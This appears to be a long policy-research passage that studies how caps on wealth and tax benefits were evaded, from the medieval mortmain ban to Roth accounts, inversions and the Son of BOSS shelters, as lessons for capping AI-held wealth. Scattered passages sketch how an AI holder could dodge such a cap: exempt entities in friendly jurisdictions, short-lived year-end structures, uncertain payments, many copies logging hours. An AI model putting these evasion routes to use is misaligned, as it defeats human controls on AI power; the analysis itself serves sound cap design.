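The Crown granted exceptions to the limits, so religious houses often needed no clever structure to acquire land. According to Raban's *Introduction*, it issued the first licence in 1280. Raban quotes an earlier historian, Plucknett, who thought that the Church kept acquiring property much as before, but that "from every gift the king took such toll as he could get". According to Nichols, who draws on Raban's counts, licences were scarce until about 1300 and peaked around 1335. By the sixteenth century, the usual charge for a licence was about three years' income from the land. Land sold for around twenty years' income, so the charge added roughly 15 percent to the price.

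Many religious houses held a general licence, which let them acquire land up to a fixed annual value. This was a numerical cap much like the example cap, and it raised the same valuation problem. Officials seem to have responded to low valuations by counting land at more than its stated worth. For example, when Kenilworth Priory received property worth 20 shillings a year, they deducted 30 shillings from its allowance. Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, suggests that the Crown may have wanted to offset underestimates and to use up the licences sooner. A modern authority could likewise add a margin to the value of any asset without a market price, but this would also penalise holders who had valued their assets honestly.

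The penalties were lighter than the statute's wording suggested. Cirencester Abbey made more than 130 acquisitions without a licence and paid £234 in fines, less than £2 for each. Nichols found no sign that it ever forfeited any of the land. Kenilworth did lose a manor it had bought without permission, and Nichols cannot explain why.

### Whether the limit slowed the Church

Raban thinks the ban limited the Church's acquisition of land at first, because the Crown issued few licences in the following twenty years. She is less sure of its long-term effect, since gifts of land to monasteries had been falling before 1279 and the law could at most have hastened the decline.

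The abbeys that Nichols studied show how hard it is to separate the two causes. St Augustine's in Bristol added very little after 1279, but the ban may not explain this, because the abbey had acquired nearly all its important churches by 1184. Lanthony Priory, under the same law, may have added more than £200 a year to its income, a large increase on its 1291 income of probably about £365.

Licence counts are also an imperfect measure. In *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church*, Raban warns that no two scholars would arrive at the same totals, although they should agree on the broad trends. The counts also miss land that religious houses acquired secretly. Jones found scores of evasions by Thorney Abbey alone, accounting for a sizeable minority of the land it gained between 1279 and 1348. Jones thinks Raban underrated the problem. Raban says in the conclusion to her book that historians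 have examined evasion at only a few houses.

The general licences also suggest that some houses may have controlled land through friends for decades before licensing it. The Crown allowed Thorney land worth £20 a year in 1314, and the abbey did not use up the allowance until 1392. Spalding Priory finished two licences in 1391, and Crowland Abbey finished one from 1327 in 1398. All three used up their allowances within seven years of the 1391 Act, which had forced houses to license or sell whatever friends were holding for them. The cap may therefore have mattered more than the houses' slow use of their licences suggests.

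The limit probably slowed the Church's acquisition of land for a generation, and fees and inconvenience may have kept slowing it after that. Even an imperfect limit can have this effect. If a charge added 15 percent to the price of land, an abbey with £1,000 to spend could buy about £870 worth.

Such a loss matters less the faster the owner's wealth grows. An estate growing at 1 percent a year needs 14 years to get from £870 to £1,000, while an AI holder that doubled its wealth every year would need about ten weeks.

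The people looking for ways around the ban were slow as well. Between 1279 and 1536, religious houses and landowners relied on about five main devices: leases, sham lawsuits, front men who bought land on a house's behalf, uses, and claims of exemption. This works out to roughly one every fifty years, and some were older than the ban. Parliament could take a century to close a loophole and still face only a handful of methods at a time. The law remained in force long after the contest had died down. Parliament did not repeal the mortmain clause of the 1290 statute until 1960, according to the official text of *Quia Emptores*.

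## History: four numerical limits in modern American tax law

The medieval records seldom show how much land escaped the ban, but American tax law since the 1980s offers examples that played out faster and have better figures. Congress has capped what people may put into a tax-free retirement account and how much state tax they may deduct. It has also set ownership percentages for companies that move their tax home abroad, and stopped investors from using certain losses to reduce the tax on their salaries. Planners got around the retirement and state-tax limits on a large scale. The ownership percentages needed repeated patches, while the rule on losses largely held.

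### Roth accounts and founders' shares

Congress created the Roth retirement account in 1997. Savers contribute income they have already paid tax on, and they owe nothing on its growth if they leave it there until they are 59 and a half. To keep the rich from sheltering fortunes this way, Congress barred single people who earned $110,000 or more from contributing. It also capped contributions, at first at $2,000 a year, but did not limit how large an account could grow.

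ProPublica's *Lord of the Roths*, which draws on confidential tax records, follows the account of Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal. In January 1999 Thiel bought 1.7 million founder's shares in the company for $1,700, or a tenth of a cent each. The purchase was within the contribution limit, and his income that year was only $73,263. He never contributed again. The account held $3.8 million at the end of 2000 and $28.5 million at the end of 2002, after eBay had bought PayPal. Thiel used the proceeds, still inside the account, to buy early shares in companies such as Facebook. By the end of 2019 the account held $5 billion.

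The law does not let savers use such an account to buy something for less than its true value, so the purchase was allowed only if a tenth of a cent was a fair price. Within about a month, other investors had paid PayPal $500,000 for a stake in the company, and another $4.5 million arrived that summer. PayPal's later filing with the securities regulator listed the founders' shares among those it had sold "below fair value". Yet the firm that held the account told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that the account was worth $1,664 at the end of 1999. The firm relied on companies to value their own shares, and Thiel was PayPal's chief executive.

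Victor Fleischer, a tax law professor, told ProPublica that buying the shares at that price through a Roth was indefensible. The founder of the firm that held the account called the purchase "very legitimate". The IRS began auditing Thiel in 2011 and closed the audit years later without demanding more tax, but the records do not show whether the auditors looked at the account. So nobody has settled whether Thiel broke the rule or used it legally.

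In 2014, Congress's audit agency, GAO, calculated that a saver who paid the maximum into individual retirement accounts every year from 1975 to 2011 would have contributed $99,500. Invested in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, that money would have grown to $353,379. Reaching $5 million would have taken returns of 18 percent a year. GAO also described a private equity firm whose employees used their accounts to buy about $25,000 worth of shares in a company the firm had taken over. Less than two years later, the shares were worth nearly $14 million.

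A very large balance doesn't prove that someone set a false price, however, so an authority that treated every balance above $10 million as evidence of abuse would sometimes be wrong. Rosenthal (2021), in *Mega IRAs Reflect Mega Legislative Mistakes*, points out that high earners can lawfully build big accounts by paying the maximum into workplace plans and buying index funds. GAO's figures partly support this, since maximum employer and employee contributions from 1980 to 2011 would have grown to about $4 million. Ted Weschler, an investment manager at Berkshire Hathaway, had $264.4 million in his Roth in 2018 and told ProPublica that he had relied on publicly traded investments.

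The IRS was poorly equipped to tell false prices from good investments. In 2009 an internal team proposed that it at least collect data on unusual assets in these accounts. The IRS took more than five years to require any disclosure, and in 2015 it could not afford to digitise the paper forms. It did not say it was ready to use the data to choose whom to audit until 2019, and each audit would still lead to an expensive argument over valuation. The IRS also asked Congress to ban the accounts from holding assets that are not publicly traded. The ban would have removed most of the valuation problem, but Congress did not adopt it.

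Congress instead made the accounts more useful to the rich. Since 2010, people of any income have been able to turn an ordinary retirement account into a Roth by paying income tax on it once. Weschler converted $130 million and paid more than $28 million in tax. According to a table from Congress's tax staff in *Revenue Estimate* (Barthold, 2021), 156 taxpayers each had at least $25 million in Roth accounts by 2019, for a total of $15.6 billion. Thiel's account would make up about a third of that.

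A bill from July 2026 would limit the balances of retirement accounts as well as the contributions. The Office of Richard E. Neal's *New Data Shows Prevalence of Mega-Retirement Accounts* (2026) presents it alongside an estimate that 208 people held $85.1 billion in retirement accounts at the end of 2024, an average of $409 million each. That figure includes workplace accounts, so it is not comparable with the one for 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Large Retirement Account Balances* (2026), people with more than $10 million across their accounts could no longer contribute to individual ones, and from 2034 they would have to withdraw half of the excess each year. People with more than $20 million would first have to withdraw everything above that amount, up to the total in their Roth accounts. Someone with $5 billion in a Roth would have to withdraw $4.98 billion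 under the $20 million rule and then $5 million under the $10 million rule, leaving $15 million.

The bill is the closest thing in American law to the example cap, and it uses the same $10 million figure. It would cover founders' shares once they became valuable, however little their owner had paid. But it would apply only to single people with incomes above $400,000 and couples with incomes above $450,000. Growth inside a Roth does not normally count as income, so a saver with almost all their wealth in one could perhaps avoid the cap by keeping other income low. The bill had not passed by September 2026, more than 27 years after Thiel bought his shares. In the gaps-and-patches model, that is a very long T for a gap that GAO described to Congress in 2014.

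### Summa Holdings and the export company

The Benenson family got around the same contribution limit without relying on a disputed price. They used a domestic international sales corporation, or DISC, a type of company Congress created to reward exports. An exporter pays its DISC "commissions" and deducts them from its taxable profit. The DISC does not have to do anything to earn the commissions and pays no tax on them. It can then pass the money to its shareholders as dividends.

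*Summa Holdings v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (Sutton, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, describes how the Benenson family used a DISC to move money into two Roth accounts. In 2001 two Benenson sons each opened a Roth account with $3,500. Weeks later each account paid $1,500 for half the shares in a new DISC, which they then placed under a holding company. The family's manufacturing business, Summa Holdings, paid commissions to the DISC, which passed the money to the holding company. The holding company paid tax of about 33 percent and sent the rest to the two accounts as dividends. Between 2002 and 2008 the family moved $5,182,314 into the accounts. Each account received about $739,000 in 2008, when the contribution limit was $5,000 and both sons earned too much to contribute anything.

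The IRS argued that Summa had in substance paid dividends to its owners, who had then put the money into their sons' accounts. The Tax Court agreed, but the appeals court reversed. Both sides accepted that every step complied with the text of the tax code. Congress had passed a special tax on DISC dividends that go to retirement accounts, which meant it expected some accounts to own DISCs, and the family had paid that tax.

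Sutton accepted that judges may look behind a label when a statute uses a word like "income" or "debt" for something in the real world. In an earlier case, a family had its business pay companies owned by its Roth accounts for services that nobody performed, and the IRS rightly treated the money as contributions. A DISC is different because Congress designed it to have no economic substance, so the IRS had little basis for objecting that this one lacked it. That left the IRS claiming it could choose the more heavily taxed of two lawful routes, though Sutton observed that it had apparently never used such a power to lower anyone's taxes.

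Sutton also borrowed a comparison from Isenbergh, the formalist critic of anti-avoidance decisions. A person who calls a dog a cow to collect a subsidy for cows does not qualify, but a rich person who buys real cows to collect it does, even if Congress never had rich people in mind. Sutton conceded that the family's arrangement might be "dubious tax policy", but he wrote that purpose "cannot be invoked to save the statute from itself" and left it to Congress to change the law.

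The opinion is stronger on the DISC than on the Roth account. Sutton treats both as devices designed to avoid tax. That is true of the account, but the contribution limit restricts how much tax a saver may avoid, and he gives the limit hardly any purpose of its own. His best reply is that Congress had already voted to let high earners convert accounts of any size, which makes it harder to say what the limit was meant to protect.

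Other judges reached the same result. In a related appeal about the same family, the First Circuit found that the arrangement broke neither the letter nor the purpose of the law (Justia, *Benenson v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, 2018). The Second Circuit also sided with the family. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, in an opinion by Collins (*Mazzei v. CIR*, 2021), overturned a decision by the full Tax Court about the foreign sales corporation, a newer type of export company. The judges called the company "essentially a shell corporation", according to RSM's *Court of Appeals rejects IRS' substance over form argument*, and thought the IRS would have won easily against an ordinary company. But the family in this case won because Congress had chosen form over substance for this kind of company.

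A better valuation would not have stopped the Benensons. The IRS never challenged the $1,500 price, and an empty company may well have been worth no more than that. It became valuable because the family then chose to send it money. The loophole came from combining two statutes that each made sense alone. Drafters would find such loopholes hard to rule out because the number of combinations grows quickly as provisions are added. A code with 1,000 provisions contains 499,500 pairs, and an AI could check all of them, while human advisers check those that experience suggests.

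### The limit on deducting state and local taxes

Most American states tax income, and people who itemise their deductions can subtract what they pay to the state from their income before calculating their federal tax. A 2017 law capped this deduction at $10,000 a year from 2018. Applying the cap requires no valuation, because a tax bill is an exact figure. This time state governments did the planning, because the cap had made state taxes cost their richer residents more.

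New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and the town of Scarsdale set up charitable funds that gave donors a credit against their state or local tax. Suppose a couple owes the state $50,000 and can deduct only $10,000 of it. They give $40,000 to the state's fund, and the state cuts their tax bill by 90 percent of the gift, or $36,000. They pay the state $4,000 more in total, but they can deduct the whole $40,000 as a gift to charity. At the top federal rate of 37 percent, this deduction saves them $14,800, so they come out $10,800 ahead.

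In June 2018 the Treasury announced that it would act, and it issued its final rule a year later. The IRS's *Contributions in Exchange for State or Local Tax Credits* (2019) relies on an old principle that a payment is not a gift to the extent that the donor gets something back. Donors must subtract the credit from their deduction, so the couple could deduct only $4,000 and would lose money on the scheme. The IRS had to abandon 2010 advice from its own lawyers that let donors ignore such credits. That advice had cost the government little while the state tax deduction was unlimited, because a donor could deduct the money either as a gift or as tax.

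The rule also covered credit programmes older than the cap, so the Treasury softened the rule in two ways. Donors may ignore credits worth 15 percent of the gift or less, and a separate safe harbour lets people still under the $10,000 cap count the non-deductible part of a gift as state tax paid. New York and its allies sued, and the Second Circuit upheld the rule, as ThinkAdvisor's *Second Circuit Confirms SALT Cap Workaround Ban* (2026) reports.

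The second workaround used the cap's exemption for business taxes. Many American businesses, including partnerships, pay no federal income tax themselves. Their owners pay it on their shares of the profits. Suppose a partner in a law firm has a $1 million share and owes the state $70,000 in tax, of which she can deduct only $10,000. The state now charges the $70,000 to the firm and gives her a matching credit. The firm deducts the tax before it reports her share, so she declares $930,000 to the federal government. The state still collects $70,000, and she saves $22,200 in federal tax, which a salaried lawyer at the same firm can't do.

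Many advisers doubted that the IRS would allow the deduction, according to JD Supra, because economically these are taxes on the owners. But in November 2020 the IRS announced that it would. Ropes & Gray's *Notice 2020-75* explains that the business may deduct the tax even if paying it is optional and even if the state gives the owners a full credit. The IRS had a textual reason for treating the two schemes differently, since the statute exempts taxes paid in carrying on a business. But the effect on the cap was much the same, because in both schemes the state collects one payment and offsets it by reducing another.

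*SALT Cap PTET Workaround* (Bloink and Byrnes, 2025) reports that at least 36 states now offer the business version. The Tax Foundation estimated that ending it would raise about $211 billion over ten years if the cap stayed at $10,000. That is close to the $20 billion a year in savings that S-Corp, a business lobby, claims in *SALT Parity State of Play*. Most of the benefit probably goes to people the cap was most likely to affect. ITEP, a tax policy institute, found that Maryland residents with incomes above $500,000 received 84 percent of the $657 million in credits claimed in the state in 2023.

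In 2025 the House voted to deny the workaround to firms of lawyers, accountants, doctors and consultants, according to Walczak's *Senate Softens Blow for Pass-Throughs Using Current SALT Workarounds*. The final law kept it for every business and left the 2019 rule on charitable credits alone. It also raised the cap to $40,000 for 2025, with small yearly increases until 2029 and a return to $10,000 in 2030, according to Cooley's *Federal Tax Legislation Extends and Increases SALT Cap, Preserves PTET Workarounds* (2025) and the North Carolina Bar Association's *PTET Election Under The OBBBA*. The higher cap shrinks by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, until it reaches $10,000 at an income of $600,000. Salaried high earners therefore still face the original cap, while business owners with the same income can avoid most of it.

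An AI holder could look for the same kind of ally. A state or country that wanted AI holders' business might create an entity whose assets did not count towards the cap. The federal authority would then have to confront another government as well as a taxpayer.

### Ownership percentages for companies that move abroad

Until 2018 the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide profits at 35 percent, but taxed foreign companies only on what they earned in America. Around 2000, several American companies carried out what tax lawyers call an inversion. Each set up a new parent in Bermuda and swapped its shareholders' old shares for shares in the parent. This made the group foreign, though its owners and factories stayed the same.

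In 2004 Congress responded by setting two ownership thresholds. If the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent, the law treats it as American and the move brings no tax benefit. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, the parent counts as foreign, but the group loses some tax benefits for ten years. Below 60 percent the 2004 law imposes no penalty. It also exempts companies with substantial business in the new home country. The Treasury at first judged what was "substantial" largely case by case, but in 2012 it replaced that standard with a fixed rule of 25 percent of the group's staff, assets and income.

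The percentages stopped the simple move to Bermuda. Companies then began merging with real foreign businesses big enough to bring the old shareholders' stake below 80 percent. When Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, combined with Ireland's Covidien in 2015, its shareholders kept about 70 percent. Because the law compared the values of the two companies, planners could also lower the stake by changing those values. Suppose an American company worth $85 billion wants to merge with a foreign one worth $15 billion. Its shareholders would own 85 percent of the result, which is too much. If it first pays them a special dividend of $30 billion, it will be worth only $55 billion, and they will own about 79 percent.

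In September 2014 the Treasury said it would ignore unusually large dividends from the three years before a merger, along with some of the foreign company's value if it was mostly cash and investments. Within a month the drug company AbbVie abandoned a $54 billion purchase of its rival Shire. The Treasury issued more fixes in November 2015. Four days later Pfizer, an American drug company, announced a $160 billion merger with Allergan, based in Ireland. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56 percent, below both lines.

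Allergan was so large because it had recently bought several American companies and paid for them partly with new shares. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would ignore shares a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the previous three years. Pfizer's owners would have held 56 of every 100 shares in the merged company, and Allergan's owners 44. If the Treasury ignored seven of Allergan's 44, Pfizer's owners would hold 56 out of 93, or more than 60 percent. If it ignored 31, the figure would pass 80 percent. Pfizer called off the merger two days after the announcement and paid Allergan $150 million for its expenses.

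The Treasury succeeded in this case because it could see the plan before it took effect. Large mergers are public and take months to complete, so officials had 19 weeks to write a rule aimed at a pending deal. An AI holder that could set up a structure on 30 December and unwind it on 2 January would leave them three days. A legislature could give officials more time by requiring, say, six months' notice before large transfers take effect, though this would also delay honest transactions.

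In 2017 a federal court in Texas struck down the 2016 patch because the Treasury had put it into force without first seeking public comment, and the Treasury had to reissue it in 2018. The patch mattered less by then, because at the end of 2017 Congress had cut the corporate rate to 21 percent and largely stopped taxing foreign profits when companies brought them home. Inversions had become rare. The patches and the lower rate both discouraged them, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

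### The 1986 limit on passive losses

In the early 1980s promoters sold tax losses to dentists, doctors and other well-paid people. An investor put money into a partnership that borrowed heavily to buy, for example, an apartment building. The rent covered the interest, and the tax code let the partnership deduct part of the building's cost each year as if the building were wearing out. The investor therefore had a loss on paper without losing any money, and could subtract it from their salary.

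Suppose a dentist deducts $100,000 of such losses over several years at the top rate of 50 percent, saving $50,000. The partnership then sells the building for what it paid. The earlier deductions result in a $100,000 taxable gain, but this is a long-term capital gain, taxed at no more than 20 percent, or $20,000. The dentist is $30,000 ahead on a building that made no money, and has also had the use of the tax savings for years.

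Under the Tax Reform Act of 1986, investors who do not take a real part in running a business may deduct its losses only against income from other such "passive" businesses, so the amount they may deduct from a salary is zero. The law treats most rental property and most limited partners as passive regardless of what the investors did or why, although people of moderate income who help manage their own rental property may deduct up to $25,000 of its losses from other income. In 1988 the Treasury added numerical tests for taking a real part, the best known of which is 500 hours of work a year.

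This rule is blunt. A retired teacher who puts $30,000 into a friend's restaurant and really loses it faces the same restriction as a buyer of paper losses. That bluntness is a large part of why the rule held. The IRS needs to establish only the source of the loss and the investor's role. It does not have to show that the restaurant was a sham, value its equipment or prove the teacher's intent.

The obvious way around the rule, buying investments that produce passive income and setting unused passive losses against it, also costs money. Promoters soon began selling such investments. But the income has to be real and would otherwise be taxable, so the investor can at most shelter one investment with another, and the losses still cannot offset salary. Few ways around the example cap would face this obstacle, since an AI that moves assets to a friendly foundation still controls them.

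The rule is bearable for honest investors because it mostly delays their deductions. The teacher keeps the unused loss for later years and can generally deduct it in full on giving up the investment. A cap on AI wealth could work similarly. If an asset's ownership were in doubt, the authority might count it towards the cap and hold the excess in escrow, returning it if the AI turned out to be right about the ownership. An over-inclusive definition would then be much less harsh than if the authority confiscated the excess.

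The loss rule may have done less to curb these shelters than people usually think, because the same Act removed most of the profit from them. It cut the top rate on most high incomes to 28 percent and raised the rate on capital gains to match. The dentist's $100,000 of deductions would now save $28,000 in tax and later add $28,000 back. The only benefit left would be the delay in paying, and the Act reduced that too by making owners spread a building's cost over at least 27.5 years instead of 19. It also abolished a tax credit for buying equipment, which other shelters had relied on. Even without the loss rule, the market for paper losses would probably have shrunk a great deal.

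Later rate changes offer a rough test of the loss rule. By 1997 Congress had raised the top rate on salaries to 39.6 percent, while the rate on gains from past deductions on buildings was at most 25 percent. Without the loss rule, the dentist's scheme would have regained about half its old value, or $14,600. Yet the mass market in real-estate losses did not return. This suggests that the rule was by then helping to prevent such schemes, although slower deductions for buildings also made them less attractive than in 1985.

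Investors get around the rule mainly through its hours tests, because they record their own hours. Since 1994, people who work mainly in property, for at least 750 hours a year, have been able to avoid having their rentals automatically treated as passive. The Tax Court regularly rejects logs written after an audit begins, but it cannot check every log that looks honest. Such a test would barely constrain an AI holder, because two hundred copies working for two and a half hours would total 500 hours.

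### Why some limits held better than others

| Limit | What the law measures | Who supplies the figure | Response to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth contributions | Price of what goes in | Often the company selling the shares | IRS lacked resources; Congress did not act |
| State tax deduction | Tax that an individual pays | The state, exactly | IRS closed one route and accepted the other |
| Inversions | Old shareholders' percentage | Mostly the stock market | Treasury patched repeatedly |
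| Passive losses | Source of the loss and the investor's role | The investor's records | Congress kept the rule broad |

Precise measurement helped less than one might expect. The state tax limit has the most exact figures, yet it still loses about $20 billion a year because the IRS accepted a way to avoid it and Congress kept that option open. Valuation was a serious weakness in Thiel's case but played no part in the Benensons'. The inversion and passive-loss limits did better mainly because officials or Congress wrote broad rules and accepted some harm to ordinary businesses and investors. In both cases Congress also cut the tax rates that had made avoidance worthwhile. Congress could not easily reduce the incentive to avoid an AI cap, since an AI holder that wants to grow will usually gain from exceeding it.

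These four limits are also a poor sample. Researchers and reporters write about a limit when someone beats it spectacularly or when a whole industry collapses, and they rarely study limits that work. Some failures also stay hidden. The public learned the size of Thiel's account only because somebody leaked confidential tax records.

The limits on individual retirement accounts, including the Roth limit, worked for almost everyone, partly because few people can buy founders' shares for a fraction of a cent. GAO estimated that about 43 million American taxpayers had such accounts in 2011. Around 99 percent held $1 million or less, with a median of about $34,000, and only about 300 held more than $25 million. That record might be acceptable for a retirement policy, where each large account costs the government some revenue. It would be much less acceptable for a cap meant to stop any single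 AI from becoming too powerful, especially since an AI that can set up companies cheaply could easily obtain founders' shares.

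## History: the mass-marketed American tax shelters of the 1990s and 2000s

Few people could have copied Peter Thiel, because his approach required a start-up of his own. In the late 1990s, however, large American accounting firms began turning elaborate tax planning into standard products, which they sold to hundreds of wealthy clients. These products are the closest human advisers have come to the cheap, repeatable legal structuring that an AI could offer.

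### From advice to products

Traditionally, a client who was planning a transaction, such as the sale of a business, asked a tax adviser how best to arrange it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) describes how KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, reversed the order. It set up a Tax Innovation Center to invent strategies, then looked for people whose tax bills made them suitable buyers. By 2003 KPMG had more than 500 "active tax products". A telemarketing centre in Indiana called thousands of companies about one product, first named S-CAEPS (pronounced "escapes"), and staff searched confidential data from clients' tax returns for likely buyers.

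KPMG could sell the same strategy many times because it reused the paperwork. For each product, it drafted a model opinion letter saying that the strategy would more likely than not survive an IRS challenge, then used that letter as the template for every buyer's. A law firm, Sidley Austin Brown & Wood, supplied a second opinion in nearly identical words, often without speaking to the client. Another law firm charged $50,000 a letter for 70 sales of an Ernst & Young shelter, according to TaxProf Blog. Even letters with no individual advice were worth buying, because a taxpayer who relies on a professional opinion in good faith can often escape penalties when a strategy fails.

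The fees rose with the tax saved. Buyers of a KPMG product called BLIPS paid 7 percent of the loss it would create on their tax returns. A $10 million loss therefore cost $700,000 and saved $2 million when set against a gain taxed at 20 percent. Salespeople explained the products on whiteboards and took back written material at the end of the meeting. Some potential buyers had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

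The law already required promoters to register tax shelters with the IRS, but KPMG never registered any of its products. In 1998 a KPMG tax professional advised his superiors not to register a product called OPIS, even if the law required it. He calculated that the average sale would earn $360,000 in fees and that the penalty for not registering would be at most $31,000.

### How Son of BOSS created a loss

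BLIPS belonged to a family of shelters known as Son of BOSS, after an earlier one called BOSS (Bond and Option Sales Strategies). They all exploited the rules for a partner's basis, the figure tax law uses to track the partner's investment in a partnership. Basis works like a purchase price, so a partner with a basis of $1 million who gets back $400,000 has lost $600,000. The basis rises when the partner contributes an asset and falls when the partnership takes over one of the partner's "liabilities", because the partner no longer has to pay it.

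The difficulty was what counted as a liability. An option gives its buyer the right to buy something later at a fixed price, and the seller has to deliver only if the buyer uses that right. In *Helmer* (1975), the Tax Court held that the seller's obligation was not yet a liability under the partnership statute, because it might never come due. A partner who contributed one option they had bought and another they had sold could therefore add the cost of the bought option to their basis and ignore the obligation on the sold one.

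Robert Ervin and his two brothers used this method after selling their cable business in 1999 for a gain of about $13.5 million each, as the Federal Circuit describes in *Jade Trading, LLC v. United States* (2010). Each brother's company bought an option on euros from the insurer AIG for $15 million and sold AIG an almost identical one for $14.85 million, paying only the difference of about $150,000. It then contributed both options and $75,000 in cash to a partnership, and withdrew about two months later with euros and shares worth about $126,000. Each brother had actually lost around $100,000, not counting fees. But he counted the $15 million option in his basis and left out the $14.85 million one. That inflated basis carried over to the euros and shares, and he claimed a loss of about $15 million, enough to wipe out his gain on the business.

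BLIPS used a loan instead. In the Fifth Circuit's *Klamath Strategic Investment Fund v. United States of America* (2009), two Texas lawyers who had made about $30 million each from tobacco litigation borrowed $66.7 million apiece at almost 18 percent interest. The bank called $41.7 million of each loan the principal and the other $25 million a "loan premium", which it paid in return for the high interest rate. The lawyers' partnerships took over the loans, but the lawyers counted only the principal as a liability. One of them left his partnership with about 67,000 euros, each worth roughly a dollar, and claimed to have paid about $376 for each.

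The trial judge accepted the lawyers' reading of the statute and agreed that the premium was not a liability. But he disallowed the losses because the loans had no economic substance.

The example cap could have the same weakness in reverse. Suppose it excluded any payment that was still uncertain on 31 December. An AI with $12 million could pay a bank $3 million for a contract that returned the money in January unless the euro doubled in value overnight. Only $9 million would then count toward the cap on 31 December.

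### Twelve years from sale to judgment

| Date | Event | Time since the Ervins' options trade |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | The Ervins buy and sell their options | – |
| December 1999 | IRS warns against the original BOSS shelter | 3 months |
| February 2000 | IRS publishes its first list of avoidance transactions | 5 months |
| August 2000 | IRS adds Son of BOSS to the list | 10 months |
| May 2004 | IRS offers buyers a settlement | 4 years 7 months |
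| August 2005 | KPMG admits fraud | 5 years 11 months |
| March 2010 | Appeals court rejects the Ervins' losses | 10 years 6 months |
| January 2012 | Appeals court gives a further judgment in the case | 12 years 3 months |

IRS officials believed that promoters had devised Son of BOSS to get around the December 1999 warning, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006). But the Ervins' trade came three months before that warning, so promoters were already selling at least one version of Son of BOSS when the IRS acted against the earlier product.

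The IRS's *Notice 2000-15* (2000) created the category of "listed transactions", arrangements the IRS has publicly identified as tax avoidance. Listing a transaction triggers duties to report it and anything "substantially similar" to it. Because that phrase is a standard, a promoter can't escape the list by changing a detail. But the first disclosure rules for taxpayers applied only to corporations, as Tax Notes' *U.S. IRS Temporary and Proposed Regulations Require Corporations to Disclose Tax Shelters* explains, and most Son of BOSS buyers were wealthy individuals. The IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000) added Son of BOSS to the list that August. The listing also required promoters to register the shelter and keep lists of their buyers. By October 2003 the IRS had listed 27 transactions.

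These shelters were very hard to detect by screening tax returns one at a time, because a buyer's return often showed little sign of them. The losses passed through partnerships, and some promoters told clients to combine their real gains and artificial losses inside a trust, so that only a small net figure appeared on the return. The IRS first discovered Son of BOSS through irregularities in audits and a confidential informant. It then investigated 36 promoters to obtain their lists of buyers, which led it to thousands of investors in Son of BOSS and other suspect deals.

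The IRS also had to work quickly, because it normally has three years after a tax return is filed to claim more tax. On the 1,958 returns that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration analysed, the IRS took an average of 877 days after identifying an investor to begin and finish the examination. At that pace, it had to identify investors within about seven months of filing unless they agreed to extend the deadline. By July 2005 it had missed the deadline on 71 returns and lost $21.9 million in tax. Congress had by then changed the law to give the IRS at least a year after it received the required information to claim tax on an undisclosed listed transaction.

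In May 2004 the IRS (2004) offered to settle with eligible buyers of the Son of Boss shelter. They had to give up the whole loss they had claimed and pay the tax with interest, but could deduct the fees they had paid to promoters. Those who had not already disclosed the deal also paid a penalty of 10 or 20 percent of the tax, while anyone who refused the offer faced a 40 percent penalty. The IRS estimated that buyers had underpaid by more than $6 billion. The IRS (2005) reported that by March 2005 it had identified just over 1,800 buyers and collected $3.2 billion from the 1,165 who were settling. The total collected eventually reached about $4 billion, according to Financial Advisor's *Tax Problems Plague Son of Boss Participants*.

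According to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), KPMG admitted to fraud on 29 August 2005 and agreed to pay $456 million. Half of this, $228 million, covered tax the government could no longer claim because KPMG had delayed handing over documents until the time limits expired. KPMG had sold the shelters as tax avoidance, but they became evasion because its opinion letters included false statements about why clients were making the investments and it deliberately hid the shelters from the IRS. In return for deferred prosecution, KPMG accepted an outside monitor and a permanent ban on pre-packaged tax products.

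The cases against individuals went less well for the government. Prosecutors charged nine people that August and more in October, but a court dismissed the charges against most of the defendants because of prosecutorial abuse. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008. The government took four defendants to trial and won a conviction in December 2008, according to Federal Tax Crimes' *Fifth Circuit Decides Klamath on Economic Substance for Tax Shelters* (2009).

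### Whether standards defeated the shelters

One explanation for the end of Son of BOSS is that judges saw through it, and the Texas lawyers' case supports this. If the courts had stopped at the trial judge's reading of the statute, the two men would have kept more than $50 million in deductions. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit Joins Other Circuits* (2009) describes the decision as one of a series of similar rulings. Congress wrote a version of the economic substance test into the tax code in 2010.

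A standard also applied to deals made before anyone had identified the problem. The Ervins lost their deductions even though they traded almost a year before the IRS listed Son of BOSS. In the gaps-and-patches model, a patch that applies only to future deals lets the holder keep whatever it gained during the delay, T. A court applying a standard can take those gains back if the authority finds the deal in time.

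But these were easy cases. Each Ervin company paid at least $834,100 in fees for a chance to make about $140,000 on the options, which no sensible investor would do. The Texas lawyers could not invest the borrowed money because the bank required them to keep at least 101.25 percent of it on deposit. The loans had a stated term of seven years, but the bank expected them to last about 72 days. The promoters had removed nearly all the risk because their customers wanted a tax loss, not a real one. A planner that tailored each deal to its holder could include just enough risk to make the case hard, though the cost would be too high for a mass-market product.

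The standard did not prevent the wave of shelters either. Courts had been striking down transactions without economic substance for decades, and an appeals court had rejected another artificial loss in 1998, the year before the Ervins' trade. KPMG's own specialists saw the danger. One reviewer resisted approving BLIPS for months before writing that he could "reluctantly live with" it. Another senior figure wondered whether the firm was charging enough to cover the risk of litigation.

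The buyers' incentives help explain why they accepted that risk. A buyer of the $10 million loss pays $700,000 in fees to save $2 million in tax, and so gains $1.3 million if the IRS doesn't detect the shelter. If the IRS does detect it, and an opinion letter prevents any penalty, the buyer repays the tax with interest and loses the $700,000 fee. Leaving interest aside, the buyer comes out ahead on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 65 percent. A 40 percent penalty would add $800,000 to the loss if caught, lowering that threshold to about 46 percent. The Texas lawyers paid no penalty, because the court accepted that they had relied on their advisers in good faith.

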